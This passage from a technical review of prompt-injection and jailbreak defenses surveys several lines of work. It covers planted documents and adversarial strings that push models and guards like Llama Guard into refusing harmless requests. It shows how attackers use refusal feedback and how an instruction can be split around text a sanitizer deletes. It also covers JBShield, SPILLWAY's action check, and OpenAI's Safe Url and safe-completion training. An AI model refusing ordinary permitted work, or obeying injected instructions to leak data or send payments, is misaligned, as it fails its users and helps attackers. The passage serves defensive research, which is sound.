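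Across nine models and three sets of questions, the models declined to answer an average of 62.1% of the questions they had answered before the attack, even though Prompt Guard had screened new documents for injections. For GPT-5.2, the figure was between 68% and 76%. Attacks that explicitly ordered a model to refuse were much easier to stop. On one set of questions, such an attack blocked 88% of GPT-5.2's answers without screening and none with it.

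A sanitizer that searches for instructions would probably leave these documents unchanged. Replacing a detector with a sanitizer would not help either, because the refusals come from the model's own safety training. The system would have to recognize that the documents are false, but a plausibility test passed 96% of them.

Guard models have a similar weakness. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, inserted short strings into users' prompts to make guards block harmless requests. With full access to Llama Guard 3, they found strings of about 30 characters that made it block over 97% of requests. The attacker has to alter the user's prompt template, for instance by hacking the user's software, so this attack is harder to carry out than planting a web page.

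Cleaning the prompt before the guard reads it did not solve the problem. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried SmoothLLM's random edits, which made the attack less successful. But when the edits changed one continuous stretch of text, the guard caught fewer than 30% of genuinely harmful prompts.

The cost rule underestimates this kind of harm because it counts one lost task per refusal, even though a single planted document can block everyone who asks the same question.

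### What attackers learn from refusals

An attacker who sees a refusal knows that the attempt failed, and a fixed error message may also reveal that a filter stopped it. The attacker can then reword the input and try again. In tests by Zhang, Xiong and Mao, strings prepared on Llama Guard 3 made GPT-4o refuse only 0.7% of harmless requests, compared with 15.5% for strings developed by watching GPT-4o's own refusals. The two attacks also differed in how they changed the strings, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

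Hiding refusals offers limited protection. An attacker who receives the answer can see whether a jailbreak worked, and the attacker in *AutoDojo* learned enough from counting successful injections. Li and colleagues needed no feedback. Documents they prepared with the small model Llama-3-8B blocked 83% of GPT-5.2's answers on one set of questions.

Flags can also help the defender identify malicious users, as Jain and colleagues suggest, and a service could then limit how many attempts each user gets. This works better for jailbreaks than for injections, because in an injection the flagged request comes from an innocent user.

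### Changes that the user does not know about

Deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. Suppose a caterer writes, "Do not confirm the order until I send the final menu." A sanitizer that mistakes "Do not" for an injected command and deletes it would reverse the caterer's request.

Deleting a passage also joins the words on either side of it. An attacker could place two halves of an instruction around a passage that the sanitizer is sure to remove, so that the full instruction appears only after cleaning. Leaving a marker in the gap and running the detector again on the cleaned text both make this harder.

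The cost rule assumes that a cleaned task keeps some of its value, but a hidden mistake can be worse than a refusal. If a summary omits the Wednesday deadline, the user may miss it, whereas a user who receives no summary would probably read the email. In that case $u$ is greater than 1, and the system should refuse or withhold instead of cleaning.

Telling users when an input has been changed reduces this risk but can give a jailbreaker useful feedback. This feedback is less of a problem with injections, because the attacker usually cannot see what the system tells the user. An email assistant can therefore say which email it changed and let the user open the original. A chatbot that rewrites a suspicious prompt can show the user the new version without revealing the detector's score.

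### One detector with two responses

Many combined defenses only stack similar methods, as CASCADE does with its guard models. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that can trigger either a correction or a refusal.

JBShield starts from the numbers that a model computes for the last token of a prompt. The main difference between these numbers for harmful and harmless prompts gives a "toxic" direction, $v_t$. The main difference between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests gives a "jailbreak" direction, $v_j$. The detector, JBShield-D, flags a prompt only if its numbers point strongly enough in both directions. A system can then refuse the flagged prompt.

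The other variant, JBShield-M, lets the model answer but changes its internal numbers $H$ at two layers, $l_t$ and $l_j$:

$$\hat{H}^{l_t} = H^{l_t} + \delta_t v_t \qquad \hat{H}^{l_j} = H^{l_j} - \delta_j v_j$$

This strengthens the signal that the request is harmful and weakens the effect of the jailbreak. The amounts $\delta_t$ and $\delta_j$ are the average differences between the groups of prompts along each direction. Like soft removal, the method keeps every word in the prompt, but it doesn't need to locate suspect tokens.

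On five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and nine jailbreaks, JBShield-D detected jailbreaks with an average accuracy of 95%. JBShield-M reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to just under 3%, while paraphrasing reduced it to 45%. JBShield-M adds a toxic signal and weakens the jailbreak signal, and it needed both changes to reach that rate. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time without the first change and 13% without the second.

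These results do not show whether cleaning or refusing is better, because accuracy and attack success rate measure different things. The most relevant test used 850 harmless requests written in the style of AutoDAN's role-play jailbreaks. The detector flagged 81% of them on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, but 3% to 9% on the other three models. Refusing all flagged prompts would therefore block most harmless requests of this kind on the first two models. Correction might preserve some of the answers, but the added toxic signal could also make the model refuse the requests. The test recorded only the flags, not the corrected answers.

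JBShield-M changed scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than 2%. This is weak evidence about how much harm false alarms do, since ordinary exam questions rarely look like jailbreaks.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also optimized three attacks against the defense. The text of their paper gives an average success rate of 0.4% for the AutoDAN-based attack, but its results for the five models average 3.6%, including 18% on Vicuna-7B. The other two attacks averaged 4.0% and 0.4%. These rates are low, but the researchers were testing their own defense, and all five models are old and small.

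### Cleaning the text and refusing the action

*SPILLWAY* combines the check on an action's target with a sanitizer for what the agent reads. If an action fails the check, the system refuses only that tool call, and the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

The sanitizer uses fixed rules instead of a language model. It removes text that imitates a conversation turn, addresses the agent about its task, or claims that someone's payment details have changed. It leaves a placeholder in the gap and records what it removed.

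The check relies on the way that tools organize data. An email program puts the sender's address in its own field, while an attacker usually controls only free text such as the body. Let $X$ be the recipients, accounts or other targets of a proposed action that appear in tool results but not in the user's request. Let $I$ be the set of targets found in trusted fields, $F$ those found in free text, and $S$ those found in text that the sanitizer removed. The main steps are:

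1. Allow the action if every target in $X$ is in $I$ and none is in $F$.
2. Otherwise, allow it if a fixed rule covers the target, for example because the user told the agent to use an address from a particular document.
3. If no rule applies and no target in $X$ is in $S$, a language model may review the action. It must judge that the user's task implies both the target and the action.
4. Refuse everything else, and ask the agent to try again with details from the user's request.

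Stricter rules apply to deleting data and granting access.

If the user asks the agent to send the caterer the guest count, the agent can reply to the address in the sender field. If an attacker plants an instruction to forward the email to a stranger, the first step rejects the stranger's address however the instruction is worded, even if the sanitizer misses it.

The sanitizer and the check also compensate for each other's weaknesses. In tests on Qwen3-8B, a user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the check and the reviewing model, used without the sanitizer, allowed a payment to an attacker's account. When the sanitizer was added, it removed the text containing that account, so the reviewing model could not approve the payment. The sanitizer also raised utility under attack by about 10 percentage points in two of the four AgentDojo environments, because the agent spent less effort on the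 attacker's task.

The table gives averages over three agent models and the four environments under AgentDojo's standard injection. The attack success rate counts only actions sent to a target the user never named.

| Defense | Clean utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 41.7% | 30.5% |
| ProtectAI detector | 33.2% | 23.0% | 6.0% |
| MELON | 52.6% | 31.4% | 9.4% |
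| Progent | 43.7% | 37.1% | 3.1% |
| DRIFT | 46.0% | 45.3% | 1.6% |
| ROPE | 39.5% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| SPILLWAY | 52.2% | 47.4% | 0.0% |

None of the 2,847 attacks succeeded against SPILLWAY, and the agent kept nearly all of its clean utility on average. However, SPILLWAY lowered utility in some settings. In the chat service, for example, Qwen3-8B completed 28.6% of attacked tasks with SPILLWAY and 41.9% without a defense. The comparison also put ROPE at a disadvantage, because ROPE used each agent's own model to decide which sources to trust. With a stronger model making that decision, ROPE's utility under attack averaged 46.8% across seven environments, compared with 54.2% for SPILLWAY.

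The perfect score is partly due to the benchmark, because one of the sanitizer's rules matches the template of AgentDojo's standard injection. But even without the sanitizer, the check stopped every attack on Qwen3-8B. The researchers then replayed injections from *AutoDojo* and *PISmith*. None of the 389 from *AutoDojo* succeeded, although four had served as examples for the rules. In a separate set of 144 injections, 1.4% succeeded. The *PISmith* injections succeeded 0.6% of the time on average.

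The attackers had not prepared any of these injections for SPILLWAY, so the results do not show how well it would resist an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker might target the exceptions in the second and third steps. The check also guarantees nothing about the content of an answer or of a message to a legitimate recipient. The sanitizer would probably remove the caterer's request for praise because it addresses an AI assistant, but a reworded version might get through. Other developers would also have to label the targets and trusted fields in their own tools.

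### What OpenAI says it does

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that filtering inputs is not enough, because the strongest real attacks increasingly resemble the lies people use to trick office workers. It describes an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that presented the theft of employee data as a routine task and worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI says classifiers usually miss such attacks because recognizing them is like recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context. This fits the poor results of detectors, including Google's Model Armor, in tests by Nasr and colleagues.

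OpenAI therefore also limits what an agent can do after an attack has fooled it. It compares the agent to a customer service worker whose company caps the refunds each worker can give. In ChatGPT, a system called Safe Url checks whether the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

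Like SPILLWAY, Safe Url can stop one action without ending the task. Asking for confirmation also addresses hidden changes, and OpenAI states that potentially dangerous actions should not happen "silently or without appropriate safeguards". The article gives no figures for how many leaks Safe Url misses or how often it interrupts a harmless task. After its automated tests found a new class of injections, OpenAI also retrained the model for Atlas, its browser agent, to resist them.

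For harmful requests, OpenAI has moved away from a strict choice between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. The method cleans the answer, not the input, by teaching the model to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives.

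During training, each answer receives a safety score $s_i$ and a helpfulness score $h_i$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets a total score of 0, however helpful it is. If a bare refusal scored 0.1 for helpfulness and a safe general answer scored 0.6, the general answer's total score would be six times as high.

This approach is meant for questions whose purpose is unclear. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's earlier model o3 for technical details about igniting fireworks. It answered in full when the question sounded like an engineering problem, but refused when they asked for the same details more bluntly. GPT-5 did not give the details when asked the engineering version, and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

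On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's when the user's intent was unclear and 10 points higher when it was malicious. These models differ in many ways, so a controlled experiment that changed only the safety training gives better evidence of its effect. In that experiment, human reviewers rated 90% of answers safe with the new method and 87% with refusal training. They found the answer from the model trained with the new method more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the answer from the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

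The automated scores probably exaggerate the gain in helpfulness on malicious requests, since the scale gives a plain refusal the lowest possible score.

Under the cost rule, safe completions preserve more value when a suspicious question is harmless, and they may also reduce the damage $L$ when the model makes a mistake. On questions related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.
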